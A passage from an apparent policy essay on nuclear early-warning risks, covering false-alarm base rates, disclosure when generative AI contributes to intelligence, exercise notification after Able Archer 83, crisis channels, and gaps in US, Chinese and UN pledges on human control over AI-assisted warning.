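Independent confirmation would prevent many mistakes, but it could also make a leader more willing to strike. In the crisis example with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, one warning was right 16 percent of the time. If a second system of the same quality, with independent errors, also gave a warning, the figure would rise to about 78 percent. That is enough for a first strike under a doctrine that sets the saving at 80 units, but not if the saving is 20. If both systems had used the same satellite pictures, the true figure might still be close to 16 percent, and a leader who treated the warnings as independent might strike when the alarm was probably false.

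He would therefore have to know where each report came from. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. Disclosure would also help with confirmation, because two analysts who have consulted the same language model may only appear to agree independently. The need for disclosure is growing. In June 2025 the head of the agency that analyses satellite images for the US military announced that Project Maven, a Pentagon system for detecting objects, would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence.

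States can also notify each other of exercises. In 1990 the Board recommended that the United States review its exercises and intelligence collection, since both could look like preparations for war. A rule that covered only large troop movements would have missed Able Archer 83, in which few troops moved, so notification would have to include rehearsals of nuclear release. Notice of the exercise alone would not have satisfied the KGB, which roughly knew its dates and expected the attack to come disguised as an exercise. But if NATO had also described what its staffs would rehearse, such as the new release procedure, Soviet officers could have compared what they heard with what they had been told to expect.

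Commanders need guidance as well, so that restraint like General Perroots's does not depend on instinct.

Crisis channels let a government ask about a warning before acting on it. A denial is weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny it and the official who answers may not know the plan. The caller can learn more by asking for a visible step, such as returning bombers to their usual base by the next morning. That would disrupt an attacker's preparations, while a state holding an exercise could usually agree.

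China may be more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that the United States could not get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence, but that China appeared "more interested in the case of AI". This interest may have limits, because an agreement on AI warning would involve both nuclear arms control and missile defence.

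Current pledges on human control mostly cover the launch of nuclear weapons, not the warning that comes before it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, but the agreement isn't binding. A 2022 working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted at the United Nations comes closer to covering warning, because it promises human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. But it does not mention AI, and a government could claim to have kept the promise if an officer read the machine's estimate before passing it on. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar words, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators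 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain subordinate to human authority, which still allows it to produce the warning. Two bills in Congress, as The New Republic describes them, have the same gap. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require a human in the loop for AI targeting and control systems, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban the use of AI in a first-strike nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) found that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI adequately dealt with systems that support decisions, which would include a program that told a president an attack was coming.
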